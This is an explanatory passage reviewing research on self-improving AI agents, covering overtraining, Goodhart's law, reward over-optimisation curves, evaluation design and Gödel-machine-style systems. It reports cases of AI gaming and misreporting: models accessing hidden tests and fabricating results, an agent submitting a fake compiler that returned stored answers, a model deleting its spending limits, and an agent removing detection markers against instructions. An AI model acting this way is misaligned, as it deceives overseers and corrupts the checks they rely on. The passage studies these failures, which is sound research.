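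A model with a lower loss can also be a worse starting point for further training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, versions trained on more text were always better. Afterwards, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on science questions. The effect did not appear in the larger OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens.

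Springer and colleagues explain this by a growing sensitivity to changes in the weights. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models, those with longer pretraining lost more of their ability to predict text. A model with one weight shows how this can reverse a ranking. If the loss curves upwards around the trained weight with curvature a, moving the weight by δ adds ½aδ²:

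| Pretraining | Loss before fine-tuning | Curvature | Loss after a shift of 0.2 | Loss after a shift of 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shorter | 2.00 | 1 | 2.02 | 2.08 |
| Longer | 1.95 | 2 | 1.99 | 2.11 |

The model with longer pretraining keeps its lead after a small shift and loses it after a large one.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes the higher curvature to learning-rate decay, the usual practice of taking smaller steps towards the end of pretraining. If this is right, the harm comes from the learning-rate schedule rather than the extra text, and developers may be able to avoid it.

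Rofin and colleagues also fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters at several learning rates. Among versions of the same model with equal loss on the fine-tuning data, those trained at higher rates had lost more of their general abilities. These were ordinary models trained on real text, so models with equal loss can differ in ability outside Liu and colleagues' artificial setting too. An outer loop that judges pretraining recipes would get a better comparison by fine-tuning each model before testing it, though each trial would take more computation.

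### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when a government relies on it to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the best-known version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms of it in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

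In the regressional form, the score combines capability with something unrelated, so choosing high scores selects for both. The unrelated part may be luck, but it may also be something the test consistently rewards, such as neat formatting, and then a retest would give the same result. Suppose formatting and capability vary independently and contribute equally to the differences in score. The top 1% of models by score are then on average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in score, but 1.9 in capability.

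The extremal form can do more damage. A relationship that holds for ordinary cases may fail for the unusual ones that a strong search finds. For example, among answers of 50 to 300 words, the longer ones may be better because they explain more, and a scorer trained on answers in this range may learn to reward length. If a search then produces answers of 3,000 words, length may no longer be related to quality.

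In the causal form, the score goes up with capability in the original data, but raising the score directly has no effect on capability. Wahi (2026) reports a likely example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. A revised prompt made a language model system adopt the vocabulary that an automated judge preferred, and the share of its explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but its precision in identifying defects did not change. Someone who understands a defect will often use the right terms for it, but a system can adopt those terms without understanding the defect any better.

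In the adversarial form, another agent has its own reasons to raise the score, such as a school that teaches only what the exam covers. A language model agent can take this role if training has rewarded it for passing tests and it can find out how a test works.

### Over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how optimising a proxy score affects the true score. Having people judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores from a large reward model, a network that rates answers, as the true scores. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, optimised a language model against one of these imitations, and checked the results with the large model. As optimisation continued, the imitation's score kept rising, but the true score peaked and then fell.

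They used two methods of optimisation. Best-of-n draws n answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest score, while reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. To measure how far either method had moved from the original model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of ln(new probability / old probability), over answers from the optimised model

If two answers were equally likely at first and optimisation makes their probabilities 90% and 10%, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or 0.37 nats. A divergence of zero means that nothing has changed. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the change in the true score:

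best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

A larger α means a faster rise at first, and a larger β an earlier decline. For an illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.25. The KL divergence of best-of-n is about ln n − (n − 1)/n, a formula that Wahi gives as an upper bound. The true score then changes as follows:

| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence | d | Change in true score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
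| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

The peak is at d = 2, or about 147 answers. The gain then shrinks slowly and disappears only at d = 4, which takes about 24 million answers. With the same α and β, the curve for reinforcement learning peaks much later, at d = 20. That does not make reinforcement learning safer, because in the experiments each method had its own α and β, and reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence for the same improvement.

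Larger reward models, and those trained on more judgements, allowed a higher true score. Penalising KL divergence during reinforcement learning did not improve the true score reached at a given distance, so in these experiments the penalty worked much like stopping early. The proxy score keeps rising after the true score peaks, so a developer has to measure the true score at least occasionally to know when to stop.

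A simple scorer can produce the same rise and fall. Suppose it judges quality perfectly, except that it gives one answer in a thousand an enormous score regardless of quality. The top-scoring answer out of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a random answer, and the top-scoring answer out of 100 is 2.3 better. Out of 1,000, the top-scoring answer is only 1.2 better, because 63% of batches that size include at least one overrated answer. Out of 5,000, it is hardly better than a random answer. A search over training recipes has the same problem, since every extra trial is another chance to find a flaw in the score.

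Later work has confirmed this pattern but shown that it is not universal. In 2024 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with DPO and related methods, which need no separate reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, shows that the result depends on how common very large errors in the score are. If errors are independent of quality and very large ones are rare enough, as with a bell curve, relaxing the KL penalty keeps raising true quality. If very large errors are more common, a model can reach any score while staying close to the original model and getting no better.

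Wahi describes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of best-of-n and similar methods, in which the true score may also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Wahi adds that distance from the original model alone does not measure the danger. A scorer that rates every answer 10 points too high does no harm however far the model moves, because the answers keep the same order. But a flaw that rewards something the model already does fairly often can do harm after the model has changed very little.

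### Scores raised by unintended means

An agent that can run programs has more ways to raise its score than a model that only writes answers. It may find a weakness in the test itself, which researchers call reward hacking. The clearest recent example comes from METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. The model's detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any public model the organisation had tested with the same harness. On some tasks it obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. The estimate depended almost entirely on how the testers counted these attempts:

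| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, by this rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. But the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours could be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a model at this level. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was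 not far ahead of existing ones.

In its documentation for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI acknowledges cases of cheating and fabricated research results (quoted in Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). Fabrication is a particular problem for self-improvement because a system that keeps a change based on an invented result will build its next changes on that change.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, measured how often the gains from a search are real. Bingchen Zhao, Dhruv Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI gave agents a quick score to improve and kept a more realistic one hidden. In 43 tasks, the agents rewrote a small piece of GPU code. The visible score was the speed of that piece alone, and the hidden score was the training speed of whole models that used it. In ten other tasks, the agents designed algorithms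 and could see their results on only some of the test cases.

In 73.8% of the GPU runs and 46.8% of the algorithm runs, the visible score improved but the hidden one did not. The problem grew as the search went on. On the GPU tasks, the gap between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a real one widened from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

The paper counts all these runs as reward hacking, but many may not have involved any exploit. Making one piece of code much faster can hardly speed up the whole model, as with the operation that AlphaEvolve improved. In the algorithm tasks, an agent may have overfitted its design to the visible cases without trying to cheat. The percentages are therefore poor evidence of how often agents cheat, but better evidence on the third premise, which fails whenever a gain does not carry over, whatever the reason.

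*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database or an operating system. Each visible test checked one feature, while the hidden tests combined features specified in the instructions. All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but they often did much worse on the hidden tests, and the gaps tended to be largest for the longest programs.

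Most of the failures were incomplete work. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its features worked separately but could not share information. Deliberate exploits were rare, but selection can favour them. In one search, an agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later submitted a "compiler" that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search discarded the real compiler because its visible score was lower.

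Stronger models had smaller gaps on average in SpecBench, probably because they were better at building whole systems. But GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that greater ability does not necessarily reduce cheating.

A search for higher scores can also reduce reward hacking, even when that is not its goal. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a search that repeatedly rewrote an agent's harness and selected versions by a numerical grade. On GPU tasks not used in the selection, the rate of reward hacking was 55% for the original agent, 39% for an intermediate version and 32% for a later one. An agent designed by people also had a rate of 39%. The researchers could not identify which rewrites caused the reduction, so another search might not produce the same result.

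### Hidden tests and closed loopholes

Hidden tests would have exposed the fake compiler immediately. Like any test set, they must not be used in the search, and the agent must not be able to access them. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gained access to hidden tests.

Tests also cover only what the people who write them thought of. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision. The compiler passed an established suite of more than 900 programs. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests but 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the difference came from faulty programs that a compiler should reject. The established suite checks only whether valid programs run correctly, so neither Claude nor its supervisors had received any feedback on how the compiler handled faulty ones.

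Showing the agent more varied tests helps in some cases by directing its effort, but it doesn't give the agent abilities it lacks. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy conflicting demands.

Developers can also remove opportunities to cheat. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi's report on its language models, describes agents that repaired software by finding a published fix instead of working one out. Xiaomi responded by adding training data on acceptable behaviour, preparing the training environments more carefully, using adversarial screening to find loopholes, and running audits throughout training.

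Asking an agent to check itself has been less reliable. In the workshop paper, agents reviewed their search for signs of reward hacking. When they had a 15% chance of doing so after each step, the reward hacking rate on the GPU tasks fell from 78.5% to 61.5%. It did not fall when the chance was 10% or 20%. There is no obvious reason why only the middle setting should work, so the improvement may be partly due to chance. On the algorithm tasks, the rate rose from 44.1% to 64.8% when agents reviewed every apparent improvement.

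### Several scores

Using several scores limits the effect of a flaw in any one of them. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic tests with human opinion. Ten AI agents each trained the same base model to be an assistant. The researchers tested the resulting models on 20 benchmarks and asked people to vote between pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. Across the ten models, benchmark progress and human ratings had a correlation of 0.73. But the model that scored best on a set of competition maths problems came eighth in the human ratings, so a search guided by that test alone would have led to a poor choice.

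The agents then used the votes to train their models further. This time the changes in benchmark results and in human ratings had a correlation of −0.19. Huang and colleagues conclude that the changes were unrelated, but the evidence is weak. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5, and most of the benchmark changes were small.

The most useful warning came from a safety test, in which one model's score for giving harmful help rose from 2.6 to 24.5 during the further training. The votes were not designed to detect this, and the agents' instructions did not mention safety. A separate score can reveal such damage, but someone has to think to measure it, and the improver has to reject changes that make that score worse.

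### Fresh tasks and changing evaluators

New tasks prevent a model from relying on answers it has memorised. They can also keep a search going after its agents have mastered the old tasks. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues argue that a fixed test eventually limits progress, because once every candidate does well on it, the score can no longer be used to tell which is best.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine is a system that improves its evaluators along with its agents. Each evaluator stays the same until a checkpoint, when a new one can replace it, but only if there is strong statistical evidence that the new one is more accurate on a fixed set of examples with known answers. The system then deletes the scores the old evaluator gave. In an experiment that kept the old scores, a new evaluator hardly changed the ranking of the agents.

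The fixed examples keep the standard from drifting, much as real training runs corrected the gain predictor in LM2LM. They also limit the method, because an evaluator scores no higher for detecting a quality that the known answers don't reflect.

Iacob and colleagues used the system to improve agents that write research papers. Four AI reviewers accepted an average of 38.8% of the resulting agent's papers, compared with 21.8% of papers by an agent from a search with a fixed evaluator and a similar budget. This is weak evidence of better papers, because AI reviewers in the same project had accepted AI-written papers at up to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. A stricter reviewer also accepted more of the new agent's papers, 29% compared with 10%, but it was not an independent check, because the system under test had trained it to correct that bias.

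On mathematical proofs, which are a harder test, the best agent's average grade was 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-built system. But the agent got full marks on fewer problems, 48.3% compared with 55.0%.

### Human review

People can notice problems that no automatic test covers, but their approval is also a proxy for capability. In RSI Arena, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a clear winner. The model whose rating improved most after further training also gave longer answers, with the typical length rising from 61 to 508 tokens. Some of the extra length was probably useful, since 61 tokens is only a few sentences.

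Huang and colleagues statistically corrected the ratings for the length and formatting of the answers. People had rated the best agent-trained model 21 points below NVIDIA's own version of the same model, but the two were level after the correction. The correction cannot distinguish padding from helpful detail, so it may also remove credit that a longer answer deserves.

Reviewers can also look for cheating in an agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and told METR about incidents inside the company. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, since OpenAI's monitoring would then probably catch more dangerous behaviour too. It warns that if later models appear to cheat less, they may have learned to avoid detection.

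This could happen without any intention to deceive. If developers train a model to avoid the cheating that reviewers catch, undetected cheating still earns a high score. METR therefore credits OpenAI for avoiding training the model's written reasoning to look acceptable, because this would put pressure on the model to conceal its intentions.

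## Whether a better model is a better improver

Even if every gain in score were a real gain in capability, the fourth premise could fail, because a model that does its tasks better may not be better at improving models. Fixing a bug and rewriting a training recipe both require code that runs, but rewriting the recipe also requires judgement about which change will help, and an ordinary programming test doesn't measure that.

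### A score for improvers

An improver's skill shows in the quality of what it produces. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, turn this into a definition. Their improver I is a program that takes a task's scoring function u, a starting solution s and access to a language model L, and returns a new solution. Its own score, which they call meta-utility, is an average over a set of tasks:

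score of I = average of u(I(u, s, L))

Suppose agent A solves 60% of a set of programming tasks and agent B solves 50%. Each receives the same harness, which solves 40% of the tasks with a third model, and the same budget to rewrite the harness. If A's version then solves 45% with the same third model and B's solves 52%, B is the better improver although A is the better programmer. HarnessOpt-Bench, a test by Ursekar and colleagues, compares optimisers in this way.

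Scoring an improver takes a lot of computation. If scoring one solution takes 20 test cases, scoring an improver that tries 30 solutions on each of five tasks takes 3,000, and a search over 30 such improvers takes 90,000. Many self-improving systems therefore rank agents by how well they do ordinary tasks, on the assumption that the best agents at those tasks will also be the best improvers.

### Changes that come with a proof

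*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes a program that doesn't need this assumption, because it changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose self-referential formulas inspired it.

The machine starts with a problem solver, which acts and earns rewards, and a proof searcher. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its code, its rewards and costs, and whatever its designers know about the environment. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the code and searches for a proof that making one now will bring more expected reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime than leaving the code alone. When it finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

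If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching, so the proof must also account for better rewrites that the machine might find later. A rewrite that brings a quick gain but would block a larger one doesn't pass. Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite the machine accepts is the best available to it, given its axioms and resources. A rewrite that only makes the machine better at finding rewrites can also qualify, if the machine can prove that more reward will follow.

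In practice, Schmidhuber's machine would almost never find a proof that a change is an improvement. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, and Schmidhuber acknowledges that his machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove.

Time is a more serious obstacle. The proof searcher tries out short programs that write proofs. In the standard form of this search, a program n bits long gets about 1/2ⁿ of the computing time. If the right program had only 50 bits and needed one second to run, the search would take about 36 million years. Computer scientists call the search optimal because the slowdown, a factor of about 2ⁿ, doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem. The machine could replace its proof searcher with a faster one, but the slow one would first have to find a proof justifying the change.

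Nobody knows axioms that would settle whether a given change improves a coding agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) considers the example of giving an agent a new tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on the language model's training and on the rest of the harness, and a tool designed for one set-up may confuse an agent in another. Developers therefore have to try the tool to find out.

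### An improver that rewrites its own code

STOP replaces the proof with a measured score. It begins with a short improver written by people, which asks a language model for several new versions of a solution, scores them and returns the best. The improver then receives its own code as the solution to work on, with the score for improvers as the scoring function:

new improver = old improver (score for improvers, old improver's code)

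The new improver rewrites itself in the next round, while the language model's weights stay fixed.

Zelikman and colleagues used a task in which the solver must find which input bits a parity function depends on, given examples that include some wrong answers. They tested each improver on new instances of the task. Average performance over five runs rose during the first three rounds when GPT-4 wrote the changes, but fell with GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral. All three models are now old, but the comparison is still useful because the starting improver and the procedure were the same each time. The weaker models made the improver worse, and the worse improver then carried out the next rewrite.

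The researchers also took one of the better improvers, after four rounds with GPT-4, and ran it on five tasks that had played no part in its development:

| Task | Starting solution | Original improver | Rewritten improver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| String puzzle | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying logical formulas | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
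| Dividing a network in two | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without wrong answers | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

So the program had become better at improving solutions to several kinds of problem. But all five are small puzzles with quick automatic scoring, and some of the gain may come from making more of the permitted calls to the language model.

The table also doesn't show that the new improver is better at rewriting improvers. Zelikman and colleagues caution that it may not be, and give this as one reason why individual runs did not improve in every round. STOP selects an improver for its results on parity problems, then uses it to do a different task, rewriting an improver. The score covers only the next step, which resembles the short-horizon bias of meta-gradients.

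The first version of STOP stated its spending limits in the improver's prompt. The language model deleted them in later rounds, so the researchers moved the limits into the scoring function, which the improver could read but did not rewrite.

### Tests in place of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) makes self-improvement as similar as possible to the task it is tested on. Each of its coding agents is a harness around a fixed language model and edits its own harness code. Zhang and colleagues argue that, since this editing is a programming task, a better programmer should also be better at improving itself.

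The search begins with an archive of one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. It uses the parent's test records to propose a new feature, and the parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, then more if it can still edit code. Any agent that still works joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

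Over 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate rose from 20% to 50% on a subset of SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real Python projects. A second search used Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The rate rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in that search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. A smaller gain on the full benchmark would be expected, because the search picked the best of many agents on only 50 tasks. The agents' changes included a tool for editing parts of a file instead of replacing all of it, and a procedure that made several attempts and had a language model choose between them.

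One control experiment tested the fourth premise directly by having the original agent write every modification, however good the later agents became. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, while the full system continued to improve. Both used the same language model, so the result suggests that the better harnesses also helped agents write better modifications. But one run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks and costs a lot in model fees, so it is hard to repeat the comparison often enough to rule out luck.

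Two other controls tested the archive. Without the archive, the system always modified its latest working agent, so a bad change made later improvements harder, and the system made very little progress on SWE-bench. A greedy version kept the archive but always modified the highest-scoring agent. It reached 39.7% on SWE-bench and 30.0% on Polyglot, compared with 50.0% and 38.0% for the full system. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded those ancestors.

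The new harness also worked with other language models, though not equally well:

| Benchmark and model | Original harness | Evolved harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

In the original harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored no higher on SWE-bench than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 20%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better in the evolved harness. A stronger model may therefore need a suitable harness to perform better, whether it is repairing software or improving an agent.

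The DGM cannot change its language model, its rules for choosing parents or its procedure for proposing features. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that people designed the proposal procedure for coding benchmarks, which limits the system in other fields. For instance, an agent that gets better at reviewing papers may be no better at editing its own code. The Hyperagents system can also modify its proposal procedure. Its control experiment freezes the part that writes modifications, to distinguish gains that depend on improving that part from gains that a fixed version could have found.

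Zhang and colleagues also ran the DGM on the problem of agents falsely claiming to have used a tool. The score depended on markers that the harness recorded whenever an agent really used a tool. One agent used its skill at editing code to remove the markers, against its instructions, which disabled the detector and raised its score without solving the problem.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

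Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested whether agents with higher scores really produce better descendants. Schmidhuber is one of the paper's authors. The other name in the title is that of the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the word *clade* for an ancestor together with all its descendants. The paper defines an agent's clade-metaproductivity, or CMP, as:

CMP = expected true score of the best agent in its clade when the search ends

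During a search nobody knows this value, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates it from every test taken so far by the agent and its descendants:

estimated CMP = tests passed by the clade / tests taken by the clade

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests and its two offspring pass 24 and 27. Agent B passes 24, but its two offspring pass 33 and 36. A's clade has passed 81 of 180 tests, or 45%, and B's has passed 93, or 52%. Both agents have two offspring, so the DGM would favour A for its higher score, while HGM would tend to choose B for its clade's higher pass rate. For each agent, HGM draws a random success rate that is plausible given the clade's record, then modifies the agent with the highest draw. The plausible range is wider for clades with few tests, so their agents can still be chosen.

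To check these estimates, the researchers took completed searches and found the highest score among each agent's descendants, leaving out the agent itself. They then calculated how well each system's estimate correlated with that score. SICA, the third system in the table, is a coding agent that always builds on its best version so far. The weighted figures give more influence to estimates based on more tests:

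| System and basis of estimate | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SICA, agent's own score | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| DGM, agent's own score | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| HGM, clade's score | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

An agent's own score predicts its descendants' success only weakly. The highest correlation, 0.444, accounts for a fifth of the variance. HGM's estimate did better on every measure, even though the researchers had excluded the whole branch containing the best descendant so that the estimate would not include the result it was meant to predict.

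Noise probably explains part of why the correlation is weak. With 60 tests and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of a score is 6.5 points. If the agents' true scores vary by a standard deviation of 5 points, noise in the agent's own score would reduce a true correlation of 0.7 to about 0.43. HGM's estimate pools many agents' tests, so noise affects it less. The cases also overlap, because an agent and its parent often have the same best descendant.

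CMP also depends on how good an agent already is, not only on its skill at improving. An agent that scores 50% and whose best descendant reaches 52% has a higher CMP than one that scores 30% and whose best descendant reaches 50%, although the second lineage improved ten times as much. Descendants inherit their ancestor's code, so a good agent tends to have good descendants even if it is no better at making changes. CMP suits a search for the best final agent, but a better test of the fourth premise would give different agents the same code to improve.

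All three systems started from an agent that solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench tasks. HGM reached 56.7%, the DGM 53.3%, and SICA, which ran into repeated errors, 50.0%. HGM therefore solved only two more tasks than the DGM, which solved two more than SICA. HGM's saving in computation is clearer. It used 517 processor-hours and the DGM used 1,231, though part of the saving comes from running tests and modifications in parallel.

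A longer search on all 500 tasks raised the success rate from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the rate rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, so about two thirds of the gain carried over.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues also prove that a system that knew every agent's exact CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that each modification uses one unit of the budget and that finding proofs uses none. HGM only roughly estimates CMP, so the theorem explains the choice of measure but does not guarantee HGM's results.

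Later systems have much higher reported scores. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), agents compare how different lineages handled the same task before editing their code. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), the Mendel Gödel Machine reached 78.3% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks where HGM had reached 56.7%. It also used a newer language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so the scores do not show which system is the better improver.

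The Red Queen Gödel Machine gives some evidence on when one skill helps with another. In its coding experiments, it improved programmers and code reviewers together. Iacob and colleagues found that nine in ten accepted edits changed code that both roles shared. Such an edit can help with both jobs, while a trick specific to one benchmark is unlikely to.

### When gains compound

If better agents are better improvers, what happens over many rounds depends on r, the ratio of each round's gain to the one before. If the first round gains g points, the total after n rounds is:

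g + gr + gr² + … + grⁿ⁻¹ = g(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

This formula applies when r is not 1. If r is below 1, the total approaches g / (1 − r), and if r is 1 or more, there is no limit. With a first gain of 10 points, the totals are:

| r | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 41 | 65 | 88 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 200 | none |
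| 1.1 | 61 | 159 | 573 | none |

With r = 0.5, the improver may still get better every round, but not fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of further gains.

It is hard to tell from the first few rounds which row applies. The second gain is 9 points if r is 0.9 and 11 if it is 1.1, a difference far too small to detect with 60 tests. r can also change between rounds. If round n adds 10/n points, the gains are 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on. They shrink every time, but their total grows without limit. This is possible because the ratio between successive gains rises towards 1. The total takes 12,367 rounds to pass 100.

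r also depends on the unit used to measure gains. An agent that starts with a 50% failure rate and halves it every round gains 25 points, then 12.5, then 6.25, so r is 0.5 in percentage points. If we instead count halvings of the failure rate, each gain is the same size and r is 1. On any test with a maximum of 100%, the gains in points must eventually shrink, even if capability keeps growing.

Several influences combine in r. Suppose the first round runs 100 experiments, 4% of them succeed, and each success adds 2.5 points, for a total of 10. In the second round, better proposals raise the success rate to 6%, but the easy improvements are gone and each success adds only 1.25 points. The gain is 7.5, so r is 0.75. If the developers also double the number of experiments, the gain is 15 and r is 1.5:

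r = 1.5 (better proposals) × 0.5 (harder problems) × 2 (more compute)

A lab that buys more chips each year could see growing gains in model performance even if its models never got better at research. Evidence that improvements compound, with each better model speeding up the next improvement, therefore has to separate the effect of the models from that of extra compute.

The series also leaves out how long each round takes. If writing proposals takes two days and testing them takes eight, a model that wrote proposals instantly would shorten the round from ten days to eight. Faster experiments would help more, but some questions need long training runs. A round can't be shorter than its shortest useful experiment, so rounds can't keep halving in length. If they could, and the first took ten weeks, any number of rounds would fit into 20 weeks.

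### Self-modification that undermines learning

An agent can also raise its score in ways that make it worse at learning. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) analyse this conflict in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, an earlier version of which was titled *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*. Utility here means whatever the agent uses to decide on a change.

One of their examples is a learner that labels points on a line as positive or negative by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 9 can produce any labels for ten points, even random ones, so a perfect fit to ten examples is no evidence that it will label new points correctly. If the agent is allowed to raise the degree whenever this improves its utility, it may never stop.

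The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of points that a family of predictors can label in every possible way, which is 10 for polynomials of degree 9. According to the theorem, the family of all predictors that the agent could reach through changes it would accept is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. "Learnable" means that for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough, whatever the source of the data, to get that close to the family's best predictor.

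The main assumptions are that examples come independently from one unchanging source, that training and validation examples are separate, that the loss has an upper limit, and that the agent changes one aspect of itself at a time. The agent makes a change when it can prove that the change will immediately raise its utility. A further result is that an agent can destroy its own ability to learn, in this strict sense, through changes that each raise its utility. This result also assumes that the utility directly rewards flexibility and that a more flexible version with an equally good fit is always available.

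As a safeguard, the paper proposes two conditions for accepting a change. The new version must beat the old one on validation data by a margin that covers the possible estimation error, plus a required improvement τ. It must also stay within a family of predictors whose VC dimension is at most K, a limit fixed before anyone looks at the validation data. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least τ, which also limits the number of changes. If the error starts at 50%, the best predictor in the family has an error of 10% and τ is 1 point, the agent can make at most 40 changes.

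Current systems meet few of the assumptions. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on noisy tests instead of proofs, its agents can change their tools and workflow together, and its score doesn't reward flexibility itself. The tasks an agent is given in use may also differ from those in its benchmark.

The division between finite and infinite VC dimension also matters less in practice because every real program has limited memory. If an agent's language model is fixed and its harness code is limited to 100 kilobytes, there are about 2 to the power of 800,000 possible harnesses. For yes-or-no predictions without randomness, the VC dimension is then at most about 800,000, so the family is learnable under the theorem. But by the paper's formula, leaving out a constant factor, keeping the validation error within 1 percentage point would take about 8 billion tasks, while the DGM judged most of its agents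 on 60 or fewer.

Learning can still succeed without the guarantee, because the theorem covers the worst possible source of data. Large neural networks are flexible enough to memorise random labels, yet they often do well on new cases. The theorem is most useful as a warning that a rising validation score is weak evidence when an agent can keep adding to its own code and memory.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the warning to safety training. People correct a model by giving it examples and feedback, so an agent that has become worse at learning may also fail to learn from corrections. The concern is reasonable but goes beyond the theorem, which shows only that a worst-case guarantee no longer holds.

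Both conditions also fail if the agent can edit the program that enforces them. Wang, Dorchen and Jin say that this program must either stay fixed or apply the same limits to changes to itself, and they do not claim to have fully solved the problem. The DGM's agents could not edit the rules for choosing parents, but they could edit the markers used to detect false claims, and one agent removed those markers.

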